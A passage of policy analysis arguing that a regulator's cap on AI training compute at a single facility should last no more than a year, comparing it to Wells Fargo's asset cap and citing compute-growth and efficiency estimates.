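Wells Fargo was still the fourth-largest bank in the United States after seven years without growth, although its fastest-growing large rival expanded by about 142% over that period. A facility under a training cap would fall behind much faster. If the largest AI training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, they will grow by 142% in roughly 200 days. The comparison is crude because assets and training runs are very different, but it suggests that even one renewal of a 180-day cap is a severe penalty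 for a tenant that trains frontier models.

The operator might survive by renting its accelerators for inference. But its current chips would probably be obsolete within seven years, and developers that needed large training runs would have left long before then.

A fixed cap would also become less useful to the public over time. After seven years of improvement at the rate Patel and Han measured between 2019 and 2025, a run of 10^25 FLOP could achieve what would have taken about 8 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, which is more than the estimated size of the Grok 4 run. By then, the cap would have driven away the facility's training business while allowing models far more capable than those it was meant to prevent.

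A training cap on one facility should last no more than a year in total. If the operator still can't report its jobs reliably by then, the regulator should begin proceedings to revoke the licence or transfer it to another company. If the remaining danger comes from large training runs in general, the government should set a standing condition for every licensed facility and update it regularly.
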